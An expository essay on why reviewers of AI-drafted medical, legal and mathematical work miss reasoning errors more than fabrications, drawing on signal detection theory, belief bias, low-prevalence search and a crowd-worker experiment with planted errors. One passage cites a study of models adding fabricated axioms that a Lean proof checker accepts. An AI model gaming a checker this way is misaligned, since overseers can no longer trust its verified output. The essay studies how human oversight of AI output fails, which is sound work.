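# Why plausible reasoning errors evade reviewers more than outright fabrications

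## Fabrications, reasoning errors and how detection is measured

AI models now draft medical notes, legal memos, computer code and mathematical proofs, and a person or another program often reviews the draft before anyone relies on it. Some errors in these drafts are fabrications, such as an invented court case, drug trial or function in a software library. Others are reasoning errors, in which every fact is right but the conclusion does not follow. A reviewer can discover that a court case does not exist with a search and very little legal skill, but finding the flaw in an argument from real cases can take as much skill as writing the argument did. Writers on AI often call both kinds of error "hallucination", a term too broad to help predict what review will catch.

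One would naturally expect reviewers to miss plausible reasoning errors more often than outright fabrications. Testing this requires definitions that distinguish the two and a measure of detection that does not give high scores to reviewers who object to everything.

### Kinds of error

A *fabrication* is an invented fact, source, quotation, function or event. A *misrepresented source* is a real source cited for something it does not contain. A *reasoning error* is a fault in how a writer draws a conclusion, and it can occur even when every stated fact is true. Reasoning errors take several forms. A *misapplied principle* is a valid rule, method or convention used where its conditions do not hold. An *omission* is a missing premise, step or check without which the conclusion does not follow. A *contradiction* is a pair of statements in the same text that cannot both be true.

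Suppose an AI model drafts a note for a doctor about a patient who has tested positive for a disease. In the patient's group, 1% of people have the disease (the prevalence). The test comes back positive for 90% of the people who have it (the sensitivity) and 9% of the people who do not (the false-positive rate). The draft lists all three figures correctly and concludes that the patient has a 90% chance of having the disease.

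The true chance is about 9.2%. Among 10,000 such people, 100 have the disease, and 90 of them test positive. Of the other 9,900, 9% test positive as well, which makes 891. So 981 people have a positive result, and 90 of them are ill. In the notation of Bayes' theorem:

P(disease | positive) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.092

The model has used the chance that a patient with the disease tests positive (the test's sensitivity) as the chance that a patient who tests positive has the disease. Sensitivity is useful for comparing tests, but the doctor needs the second probability. Psychologists call this error base-rate neglect because the person making it ignores how rare the disease is.

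Reviewers are prone to base-rate neglect too. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a similar case from breast screening, where the chance of cancer after a positive result is about 7%, and reports that physicians mistakenly give the test's sensitivity as the answer. *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) reports that two GPT models answered a mammography question with the frequency of the disease. Google's Bard got the question wrong in March 2023 but right when retested that August. A current model would be unlikely to fail on such a familiar puzzle, but the example is still useful because the calculation is short. *CogBias* (2026) reports that presenting the figures as counts of people, like the 10,000 above, reduces base-rate neglect in both humans and language models.

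The same wrong 90% can reach the doctor by other routes.

| Kind of error | What the draft contains | What a reviewer must do to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A 90% chance of disease, with a citation to a trial that nobody ran | Search for the trial |
| Misrepresented source | A 90% chance of disease, with a citation to a real trial that measured a sensitivity of 90% | Open the trial report and compare it with the sentence |
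| Misapplied principle | All three figures, with the sensitivity in the place of the chance of disease | Know that sensitivity answers another question, and redo the sum |
| Omission | The sensitivity alone, then the conclusion of 90% | Notice that the prevalence and the false-positive rate are missing, find them, and do the sum |
| Contradiction | A 90% chance on page one; on page three, a remark that only one in eleven people with a positive result is ill | Remember page one while reading page three |

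To catch the invented trial or the misreported one, the reviewer needs an *external reference*, which is something outside the text to check a claim against, such as a cited paper, a test, a specification or a proof checker. A medical librarian with no training in statistics could do this check. The misapplied principle and the contradiction are fully visible in the text, and looking up sources won't help the reviewer find them. The omission is difficult for a different reason, because the draft contains no false premise for the reviewer to point to.

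These kinds overlap. Whoever misreported the real trial probably did so because of the same confusion about sensitivity, so the misrepresented source also contains a reasoning error. A reader who is quick at arithmetic could fairly call the misapplied principle a contradiction, since the three figures imply 9.2% and the draft gives 90%. The difference between the two depends partly on how much work it takes to see the conflict, which varies with the reader.

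Published classifications have the same unclear boundaries. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark of the errors that legal AI agents make, grades citation errors. The crudest is citing an article that doesn't exist, such as Article 1300 of China's Civil Code, which ends at Article 1260. A model may also cite a real article for the wrong rule, such as citing Article 1062 on a couple's joint debts when it governs their joint property. Other errors include letting a local regulation override a superior statute and citing the wrong paragraph of the right article. Anyone who knows the Code's length can dismiss Article 1300, but deciding which law outranks another takes some legal knowledge. The benchmark puts sources that the model misdescribes and sources that do not apply to the case in a single class, although a reviewer who opens the source will settle the misdescription at once and may remain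 unsure whether the source applies.

Other researchers classify these errors differently. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) groups invented sources with wrongly attributed ones as "referential" errors and puts invalid reasoning steps in a separate "logical" category. *HAD* (2025) instead counts confusing cause and effect as a factual error. It also separates invented entities from invented claims or quotations about real entities. Both are fabrications, but an invented quotation from a real judge is harder to spot than an invented judge, because a quick search will show that the judge exists.

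Even a proof can contain a fabrication. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) examines models that translate arguments into Lean, a language in which software can verify every step of a proof. Its list of errors includes the fabricated axiom, a premise the model adds that is not in the original argument. Lean will accept whatever follows validly from that premise, so a reviewer can find the fault only by comparing the proof with the original argument.

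### Slips and mistakes

Psychologists who study human error made a related distinction long before language models existed. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his 2008 book *The Human Contribution*, James Reason sorts errors by whether the plan or its execution was at fault. In a slip, the plan is sound but the action goes wrong, as when a physician means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams and writes 5. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as a nurse delivering a dose late. In a mistake, the person acts as intended, but the plan is wrong.

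Reason further divides mistakes into rule-based and knowledge-based ones. People make rule-based mistakes when they think they recognise the situation, sometimes by misapplying a normally good rule. Reason's example is a family doctor who sees a feverish child during a flu epidemic and fails to identify meningitis. Knowledge-based mistakes happen when people have no suitable rule. For instance, a junior doctor leaves an antibiotic dose unchanged because he does not know that kidney disease calls for a lower one.

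The 90% in the medical note is a rule-based mistake in this sense. Fabrication is harder to classify. It resembles a slip in that a reviewer can catch it by comparing it with something definite, much as recalculating catches the mechanical errors that auditing researchers distinguish from conceptual ones. But a slip departs from what someone meant to do, and it is unclear what, if anything, a model means to do when it invents a trial.

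Reason considered mistakes "much harder to detect than slips, lapses, trips and fumbles", in a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. In *Prospective issues for error detection*, Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005) explain that mistakes are harder to detect because the action fits the plan, so only the outcome can reveal the error, whereas someone who slips can notice that the action does not match the intention. *Detection of Everyday Errors*, a diary study of nearly 600 slips and mistakes, also distinguishes detection through the action from detection through its outcome. A wrong probability in a medical note may have no visible outcome until further tests come back.

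The experiments were small, and their results are mixed. In *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, Allwood and Montgomery (1982) had ten people think aloud while they solved two problems and told ten others to check each step as they went. The participants detected 25 of their 56 errors while solving the problems, and about half of the detected errors were computational. An extreme value most often alerted them to an error, but a mistaken 90% chance of disease after a positive result from a decent test would not look extreme. The instructions to check eliminated nine errors, though people tended to follow them in a routine way. In a 1984 study by Allwood, sixteen participants caught 87% of their errors of execution and 52% of their errors of method.

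That gap did not hold everywhere. In a 1987 study by Rizzo and colleagues of people working with a database, 16% of slips and lapses went unnoticed in one condition, compared with 14% of rule-based mistakes and 18% of knowledge-based ones. In the other condition, the figures were 5%, 6% and 32%. Rule-based mistakes, which most closely resemble misapplied principles, went unnoticed about as often as slips and lapses. One likely reason is that a database gives feedback, since a query based on the wrong rule returns the wrong records.

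All these people were looking for their own errors, whereas a reviewer of AI output is checking work they didn't produce. Blavier and colleagues describe research in which operators readily caught their own slips but needed an outsider to see that a diagnosis was wrong, because they had become fixed on it. They also report that outsiders detect mistakes more easily than slips, and do better if they are experts in the field. So the research on slips gives no general reason to think that a second reader will miss reasoning errors, but it does give reason to worry about one who would have made the same mistake, such as a physician who also takes sensitivity for the chance of disease.

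### Three ways past a reviewer

An error can survive review because nobody checks it, because somebody checks it and misses it, or because somebody notices it and lets it through. The chance that review captures the error is the product of three probabilities:

P(capture) = P(checked) × P(noticed, if checked) × P(acted on, if noticed)

Checking a claim takes more than reading it. A reviewer checks a citation by looking it up, and an inference by working out whether the conclusion follows. Everyone who reads the note sees the 90%, but far fewer will redo the calculation.

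Hypothetical numbers show why the factors are worth keeping separate. Suppose reviewers look up one citation in five, expose an invented source 95% of the time when they look it up, and act on 90% of what they find. They capture 0.20 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 17% of fabrications. Suppose they also work through half of the inferences, notice half of the faults in those, and insist on a correction 70% of the time, since an author can defend a disputed inference more easily than a nonexistent trial. They capture 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.70, or about 18% of reasoning errors.

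The totals are nearly equal, but more thorough checking would help much more with fabrications. Reviewers would catch 86% of the fabrications if they looked up every citation, but only 35% of the reasoning errors if they worked through every inference. To catch more of the reasoning errors, they would need more skill or better tools.

Blavier and colleagues favour dividing error handling into detecting that something is wrong, identifying what it is, and recovering from it, and people can manage one stage without the next. SKYbrary's *Human Error Types* (2024), an entry in an aviation safety reference, puts average self-detection at 86% for slips and lapses, 73% for rule-based mistakes and 70% for knowledge-based mistakes. The shares that people both detect and correct are roughly 70%, 50% and 25%. On those figures, people correct about four in five of the slips and lapses they notice, but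 little more than a third of the knowledge-based mistakes. A study that measured only detection would find a modest difference between error types and miss the large difference in how often people correct them. SKYbrary gives no source for the numbers, so they are better as an illustration than as a measurement.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

The *detection rate* is the share of the errors in a text that a reviewer flags. Measuring it requires knowing how many errors the text contains, which nobody knows in ordinary use, so researchers insert errors on purpose, called *planted errors*. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, a study of AI-assisted student writing, the text contained twelve planted errors: four fabricated citations, four logical fallacies and four conclusions that did not match their evidence. The 639 participants caught 53.9% of them on average.

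The method is limited to errors that researchers can recognise themselves, and a planted fallacy may be cruder than one a model would produce unprompted. Participants who know that their task is to find faults will also check more than a busy doctor does, so the first factor in the product will be higher than in everyday practice.

A detection rate can mislead for a simpler reason: a reviewer who flags everything scores 100%. The missing figure is the *false-alarm rate*, the share of error-free items that a reviewer flags as faulty. Signal detection theory, which began in the study of perception, combines the two rates in a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

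d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here "hits" is the detection rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A reviewer who flags sound and faulty items at the same rate has a d′ of 0, whether that rate is 10% or nearly 100%.

A strict reviewer might flag 80% of faulty medical notes and 50% of sound ones, which gives a d′ of 0.84 − 0, or 0.84. A lenient reviewer might flag 60% of faulty notes and 10% of sound ones, for a d′ of 0.25 − (−1.28), or 1.53. The lenient reviewer has the lower detection rate but is much better at telling faulty notes from sound ones. The strict reviewer catches more faulty notes because they are more willing to flag any note. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* also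 uses signal detection theory, to separate people's ability to tell real news from fake from a general tendency to judge news one way or the other.

When errors are rare, that readiness to flag notes produces far more false alarms than correct flags. In a batch of 1,000 notes of which 20 are faulty, the strict reviewer flags 16 faulty notes and 490 sound ones, so about 3% of the flags are right. The lenient reviewer flags 12 faulty notes and 98 sound ones, so about 11% are right. The detection rate plays the same role here as sensitivity in the medical test example, and anyone who takes "detects 80% of errors" to mean "a flagged note is probably faulty" makes the same mistake as in that example.

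To compare kinds of error, researchers would ideally count false alarms separately for each kind. Reviewers may call an argument weak more readily than they accuse an author of inventing a source, in which case they would catch more reasoning errors but also reject more sound reasoning. If a study reports a single overall false-alarm rate, or none, its detection rates still show what share of errors reviewers missed, which is what matters to the patient. They don't show which kind of error reviewers are better at recognising. The d′ formula also assumes that a reviewer's impressions of sound and faulty items follow normal curves of equal spread, and it gives no finite value when the detection rate or false-alarm rate is exactly 0 or 100%.

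### Scalable oversight

The discussion so far has assumed a reviewer who could judge the work given enough time. *Scalable oversight* covers methods for supervising AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot easily judge unaided, for example by having a second model criticise the first. The type of error matters here because supervisors who lack expertise can catch only some errors by checking an external reference. A supervisor who cannot follow a proof in number theory can still look up whether the theorem it cites exists, but cannot tell whether the theorem applies at the step where the model uses it unless somebody has put the whole proof into a form that a proof checker can read.

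## What psychology predicts about checking facts and checking inferences

Inferences usually take more effort to check than facts, which is the simplest reason to expect reviewers to miss more reasoning errors than fabrications. Psychologists have studied other influences that could also matter: conclusions the reader already believes, prose that reads smoothly, long runs of sound work, and trust in machines. Some of these would make reviewers miss more errors of every kind. False facts can also be hard to spot. In one well-known experiment, people overlooked false statements about things they knew perfectly well.

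Participants in these experiments mostly judged syllogisms, answered trivia questions or searched pictures for tools and weapons. They weren't reviewing AI output, so the results only suggest what to expect when people review it.

### The cost of a check

A reviewer can check a citation by putting its title into a search engine, but to check an inference, they have to work out which principle the author relied on, recall when it holds, decide whether this case qualifies, and then draw the conclusion again.

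A reviewer with limited time has reason to check a claim only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost:

p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance that the claim is faulty, q is the chance that a check would expose the fault, L is the harm that catching it would prevent, and c is the effort the check takes. Suppose that looking up a source takes one minute and exposes an invented one 95% of the time, while reworking an inference takes 20 minutes and exposes half of the faults. If 5% of sources and 5% of inferences are faulty, looking up a source is worthwhile when catching an error would save more than about 21 minutes. Reworking an inference is worthwhile only when catching an error would save more than 800 minutes, or over 13 hours. For a reviewer who doesn't know the principle, q is close to zero and the check is hardly ever worth making.

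These numbers are invented, but people do seem to limit the effort they put into judging inferences, even when that is their whole task. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, had undergraduates think aloud while deciding whether a conclusion followed from a short passage. In about 40% of cases, the students mentioned the conclusion but neither of the premises. They worked from the premises to the conclusion only about a quarter of the time.

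Facts aren't always easier to check than inferences. A reviewer may have no practical way to verify an unpublished laboratory result or a remark from a private meeting, and a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that an obscure trial doesn't exist. Some inferences, such as the sum of a column of figures, take seconds to redo. The explanation based on effort therefore predicts that reviewers will miss more of the errors that are hard to check, whether those are errors of fact or of inference. Fabricated citations are among the easiest errors to check, and misapplied principles are among the hardest.

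### Believable conclusions

Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion seems true. Evans and colleagues used cigarettes and addiction as one of their topics. Suppose that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which most people find hard to believe. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, because the premises allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette. But this second conclusion is obviously true in reality, so a reader can easily accept it without noticing that the argument fails to establish it.

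The students were told to assume that everything in the passage was true and to say whether the conclusion necessarily followed. The table shows how often they said it did.

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

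In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises. The third experiment put more stress on logical necessity, but students still accepted two-thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions and very few of those with unbelievable ones.

If rejecting an argument counts as flagging it, these rates can be converted to d′. In the third experiment, d′ is about 0.9 for believable conclusions and 1.6 for unbelievable ones. In the first, it is 0 and 1.3. On these figures, students judged logic better when they found the conclusion unbelievable. *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect With ROCs* (Dube, Rotello and Heit, 2010) disputes that reading. It used confidence ratings and concluded that a believable conclusion makes people readier to accept an argument, without making them worse at telling valid arguments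 from invalid ones. On either reading, people accept invalid arguments that have believable conclusions.

Psychologists also disagree about why belief bias happens. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues set out two main explanations in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. On the "selective scrutiny" account, people look at the conclusion first and examine the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. On the "misinterpreted necessity" account, people don't properly understand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, and may accept one that is merely compatible with the premises.

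The two accounts suggest different remedies. If reviewers scrutinize arguments selectively, telling them to check every step should help. If they misunderstand logical necessity, they can check an argument and still pass it. The students' spoken reasoning gives some support to the second account. Evans and colleagues found that students who mentioned only the conclusion accepted 73% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, while those who reasoned from the premises still accepted 54%. Students were also slightly more likely to go on to consider the premises when the conclusion was unbelievable, but the difference was too small to explain the results.

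Misunderstanding necessity would be especially harmful with omissions. When a draft leaves out a necessary premise, its conclusion is usually compatible with everything on the page, so a reviewer who looks for a contradiction will find none.

People seem to register, at some level, when belief and logic conflict. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found that people were slower and less accurate when the two conflicted. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning*, a study of how long people inspect such problems, attributes the delay to the time people take to resolve a conflict they have noticed. A reviewer in a hurry may not take the time to resolve it.

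Belief can also keep fabrications from being checked. A doctor who expects a drug to work has less reason to look up a fabricated trial that supports it. But if the doctor does search for the trial, it won't turn up, whatever the doctor believes. With an inference, the doctor's beliefs can affect both the decision to check and the result of the check. I expect belief bias to matter most for reasoning errors with plausible conclusions, and to do little to hide errors with absurd ones.

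### Judging someone else's argument

People are often poor critics of their own arguments but better critics of other people's. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. Participants answered five logic problems and wrote an argument for each answer. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and argument supposedly from another participant, and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers presented participants' own answer and argument as someone else's, and told them they had given a different answer.

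About half of the participants (53% in one experiment and 46% in the other) later said they had noticed the switch, and the researchers excluded them from the main analysis. Of the rest, 56% and 58% rejected their own argument. They rejected their own invalid arguments more often (66% and 69%) than their valid ones (41% and 43%).

In the second experiment, participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it. Writing the argument rarely changed their minds, and they were no more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. They became more discriminating minutes later, when they thought the argument was someone else's.

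This is encouraging for reviewers of AI output, but the improvement was modest. The rejection rates correspond to a d′ of only about 0.6 or 0.7, and participants rejected many sound arguments along with the bad ones. The participants who remained in the analysis were also weaker at the problems, because those who had answered correctly were more likely to notice the switch.

The more important reason is that the researchers had told participants that they favoured a different answer, so participants were judging an argument against what they took to be their own view. Trouche and colleagues think disagreement with a conclusion prompts careful evaluation, and they expect people to be lax with anyone's argument if they agree with its conclusion. Someone who reads an AI model's draft before forming an opinion has no opposing view to prompt that care, and someone who asked the model to defend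 an opinion they already hold is in much the same position as a person checking their own argument.

A reviewer might therefore do better to work out an answer before reading the model's. Similarly, according to *Cognitive miserliness in argument literacy* (2022), people recognise fallacies better when they are told to consider the opposite perspective or when they are in a dialogue. Familiarity with fallacies helps too. These measures would help little with invented citations, which a reviewer can expose without having a view about the conclusion.

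### Fluent prose and false facts

Readers who don't check a claim still form an impression of it, which depends partly on how easy the text is to process, a quality psychologists call fluency. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed people statements about where cities are, in colours that made them easier or harder to read. People were more likely to judge the easier-to-read statements true.

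Language models write smooth, well-organised prose whether or not the content is sound, so fluency should make both invented trials and faulty inferences more believable. How well a sentence reads doesn't affect whether a search finds the trial, but a reader who judges an inference by whether it "sounds right" is still relying on the prose.

In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), however, Sperber and colleagues argued that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. People assess the source for competence and honesty, and the content for consistency with what they already believe.

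If that is right, readers are most likely to notice an error when it conflicts with something they know. Both fabrications and reasoning errors can avoid such a conflict. An invented trial of an unfamiliar drug does not conflict with anything the reader knows, and neither does the 90% in the medical note if the physician would make the same mistake as the model.

Vigilance about the source may affect effort more than judgment. Mercier and Sperber (2019) predict that a speaker's standing will influence how hard people try to understand an argument, but that people who try equally hard will reach the same verdict whoever the speaker is. In one test, people evaluated equally strong arguments from highly trusted and highly distrusted sources, and the source did not seem to change their evaluations. If this also holds for AI, telling reviewers to distrust a model might lead them to examine more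 of its arguments without making them better at finding the flaws.

The best-known evidence that people miss plain factual errors is the Moses illusion. In *From Words to Meaning* (1981), Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", even though they knew the ark was Noah's and had been warned that some questions might contain a mistake. The illusion only works if the wrong name is close to the right one, so few people would accept the question if it were about Nixon.

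These people already knew the correct fact but failed to compare it with what they were reading, probably in part because the question drew their attention to the number of animals. A citation in an AI draft can escape notice in the same way, because the reader is thinking about the claim it supports. A real journal, a plausible title and a familiar author's name make an invented paper harder to notice, just as Moses is harder to notice than Nixon as the wrong name in the question.

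Reading is an unreliable way to catch false facts, even for experts who know the right ones. False facts are easier to catch than faulty inferences mainly when someone stops reading and looks the facts up.

### When errors are rare

Reviewers also have to read long stretches of sound work. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. When 10% of the images contained a target, they missed 16%, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Psychologists call this tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare the low-prevalence effect.

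Boredom is one possible reason, but signal detection theory shows that a perfectly alert reviewer could do the same thing. Suppose each item gives the reviewer an impression of faultiness, x. Impressions of sound items average 0, those of faulty items average d′, and both vary with a standard deviation of 1. A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should flag an item when it is more likely to be faulty than sound. If p is the share of items that are faulty, the tipping point comes where

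exp(d′x − d′²/2) = (1 − p)/p

The left side is how much more often faulty items give that impression than sound ones do. The right side is the odds that an item is sound before the reviewer looks at it. Solving for x gives the best threshold:

x* = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

The detection rate is then Φ(d′ − x*), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The table shows the results for a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5.

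| Share of items that are faulty | Threshold x* | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 77% | 23% |
| 5% | 2.71 | 11% | 0.3% |

The reviewer can tell faulty items from sound ones equally well in both rows. In a batch of 1,000 notes with 50 faulty ones, a reviewer using the stricter threshold for flagging catches about six faulty notes and wrongly flags about three sound ones. That gives an accuracy of just over 95%, while approving everything unread would give 95%. With the old threshold, the reviewer would catch 39 of the faulty notes but also flag about 215 sound ones, and accuracy would fall to 77%.

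The problem is the goal of maximizing accuracy, which treats a missed error and a needless query as equally bad. That is seldom true of medical notes. If a missed error is 19 times as bad as a needless query, the best threshold in the 5% batch returns to 0.75 and the detection rate to 77%.

Real people behave in broadly this way. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not change significantly overall. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so publication bias may have exaggerated the effect. Expertise made no reliable difference.

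Researchers disagree about what causes the misses. Two years after the original experiment, Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, had 20 people look for tools among other objects. When people could not correct their answers, they missed 10% of the tools if half of the displays contained one and 31% if only 2% did. People who could press a key to reverse their previous answer missed 4% and 10%, with no statistically significant effect of rarity. Many of the original misses apparently happened because people answering in under three seconds pressed the wrong key. Someone reviewing a legal memo has more time, so the shift in willingness to object is probably the more relevant part of the effect.

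Feedback also affects how people judge borderline cases. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), people judged whether dots on a scale from purple to blue were blue. When blue dots became rare, people who learned after each answer whether they were right called fewer borderline dots blue. People who got no feedback called more of them blue. The paper describes an earlier experiment by Levari and others with the same result for judgments of whether proposed scientific studies were unethical.

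Reviewers of AI output seldom learn about the errors they missed, so they might become stricter as models improve, rather than more lenient. In visual search, however, Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards leniency was smaller without feedback after each trial, and in some applied tasks it disappeared but did not reverse. The 11% in the example is best read as the detection rate of a reviewer who has learned how rare errors are and cares only about accuracy.

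### Rare kinds of error

Reviewers could miss one kind of error more often if it were rarer than the other, but rarity alone gives no reason to expect more trouble with reasoning errors than with fabrications. Several studies cited in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found that when people search for two kinds of target at once, they miss the rarer kind more often. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

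How precisely people can picture a target also affects how often they miss it. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?*, people searched for specific objects and for anything in a broader category. When the category targets were rarer, people missed 37.5% of them and 5% of the specific objects. The gap disappeared only when category targets were four times as common. An invented citation is a fairly specific target, while "any step that doesn't follow" is a broad category. The comparison is loose, since finding an object in a picture takes much less thought than evaluating an argument.

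Tests meant to keep reviewers alert could even widen the gap between catching fabrications and catching reasoning errors. Airport security agencies insert images of fictitious weapons into baggage scans to monitor and train screeners, and an organisation could plant errors in AI drafts for the same purpose. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried something similar with people searching for a T or an O among other letters. When every planted target was a T, people found more of the real Ts but no more of the Os, and the reverse held when every planted target was an O. By analogy, reviewers tested only with fake citations might get better at spotting those but not other errors.

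### Trust in automation

People who supervise a reliable machine tend to watch it less closely. In their research review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. They also described automation bias, in which people overlook a problem because the system gave no warning, or follow the system's advice when it is wrong.

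Complacency should lower the chance of checking anything, including citations. Whether it affects some errors more than others depends on which checks a busy reviewer drops first. If reviewers drop the checks that take the most effort, they will miss more reasoning errors. But a reviewer may instead trust a usually reliable model with routine facts and spend the remaining time on the argument, which would let more fabrications through.

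### Predictions for each kind of error

The explanations can all be true at once, but they make different predictions about the kind of error that reviewers will miss.

| Explanation | Does it predict more misses for reasoning errors? | What should raise detection |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | Yes, when sources are easy to look up and the inference takes expertise | Cheaper checks |
| Belief bias | Yes, when the conclusion is plausible | Forming a view before reading the draft |
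| Fluency | Only if reviewers look up facts but judge inferences by how they read | Checks that don't depend on the prose |
| Epistemic vigilance | No; it depends on whether the error clashes with what the reader knows | Reviewers with relevant knowledge |
| Low prevalence | No, unless reasoning errors are rarer or harder to recognise | Giving more weight to missed errors |
| Automation complacency | No, unless reviewers drop the expensive checks first | Fewer competing tasks |

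Experiments could distinguish between some of these explanations. If the effort of checking sources is the obstacle, a tool that shows reviewers each cited passage next to the claim should help them catch fabrications and misrepresented sources, but it should do little to help them catch misapplied principles. If belief bias is at work, reviewers should catch the same logical flaw more easily when it leads to an implausible conclusion.

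Low prevalence can also magnify a difference in detection that has another cause. Suppose reviewers have a d′ of 2.5 for fabrications, because they can look them up, and 1.5 for reasoning errors. In separate batches where half the items are faulty, reviewers aiming for accuracy would catch 89% of the fabrications and 77% of the reasoning errors. If only 5% of the items were faulty, they would catch 53% of the fabrications and 11% of the reasoning errors. An experiment that plants errors in half its items could therefore find a small gap even if the gap in everyday review is large.

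## Experiments in which people judge AI output with known errors

Most experiments on AI advice record whether people reached the right answer, which doesn't show how they came to accept a wrong one. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed this research and found that nearly every study measured whether people relied on wrong answers. Few measured whether anyone doubted or checked an answer, and none compared categories of content.

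### Omissions, contradictions and fabrications compared

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of error types. In the study, 800 crowd workers in the United States each saw one picture, a short description of a social situation, and an AI model's step-by-step explanation and verdict on whether the conduct was morally acceptable. They then said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

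GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, wrote the sound explanations. To plant an error, the researchers picked a sentence that the verdict depended on. For an omission, they deleted the sentence and smoothed the surrounding text. For a contradiction, they rewrote it to conflict with an earlier step. For a fabrication, which they call a "hallucination", they added a plausible detail that neither the picture nor the description supported. Two annotators checked a sample of 120 altered explanations and found the intended error in 95.8% of them.

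The d′ values below follow from the detection rates and the 15.5% false-alarm rate.

| Explanation | Workers who flagged an error | d′ | Agreement with verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Fabrication | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People caught contradictions, which are reasoning errors, about as often as fabrications, but they caught far fewer omissions. So the experiment doesn't support the simple claim that people catch fabrications most often and reasoning errors least often.

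Park and colleagues suggest that contradictions and fabrications give the reader something definite to find, whereas a reader can catch an omission only by noticing that something is absent. The picture probably also made fabrications easier to catch, because workers who doubted a detail could look for it on the same screen, while a lawyer who doubts a citation has to leave the memo and search. Even with the picture, a third of the workers missed the fabrication.

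The omissions are harder to interpret. People often leave premises unstated, and a worker who silently supplied the missing step may have seen nothing to object to. The deleted sentence also came from a sound explanation, so restoring it would often have repaired the argument. The omission in the medical note described earlier is more dangerous because the missing prevalence would overturn the conclusion. Some of the 60.6% who missed an omission were probably reading reasonably. Park and colleagues acknowledge this problem but report that omissions remained among the strongest predictors of misplaced trust when they excluded borderline cases.

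None of the explanations in the experiment centered on a misapplied principle, so the results provide little evidence about reviewers who don't know when a rule applies. Crowd workers judging everyday moral situations may also differ from professionals reviewing work in their own field.

### Agreement with the verdict

Park and colleagues used MORALISE, a collection of labeled moral scenarios. Half of the explanations ended in a verdict that matched the MORALISE label, and half ended in the opposite verdict. Workers flagged more of everything when the verdict was wrong.

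| Explanation | Flagged, correct verdict | d′ | Flagged, wrong verdict | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | – | 27% | – |
| Omission | 31% | 1.3 | 48% | 0.6 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 1.9 | 82% | 1.5 |
| Fabrication | 51% | 1.8 | 78% | 1.4 |

A wrong verdict seems to have made people readier to object without making them better at telling flawed explanations from sound ones, much as Dube, Rotello and Heit argued about belief bias. Detection rates rose, but false alarms rose even faster, and d′ fell for every kind of error.

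There are two reasons to be cautious about that reading. The 4% comes from a handful of people, so the d′ values for correct verdicts are rough. And when an explanation leads to a wrong moral verdict, a worker who calls the reasoning faulty may be right, even though the researchers count the explanation as sound. Either way, workers missed errors of all three kinds more often when the verdict was correct, and fewer than a third of them caught an omission in that case.

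Workers who missed a planted error rated their trust in the model at 3.12 on average, close to the 3.23 for sound explanations, while those who flagged one rated it at 1.99. Noticing the error may not have caused the lower trust, because workers always answered the question about errors first, and those who had just reported one may have felt bound to give a low rating.

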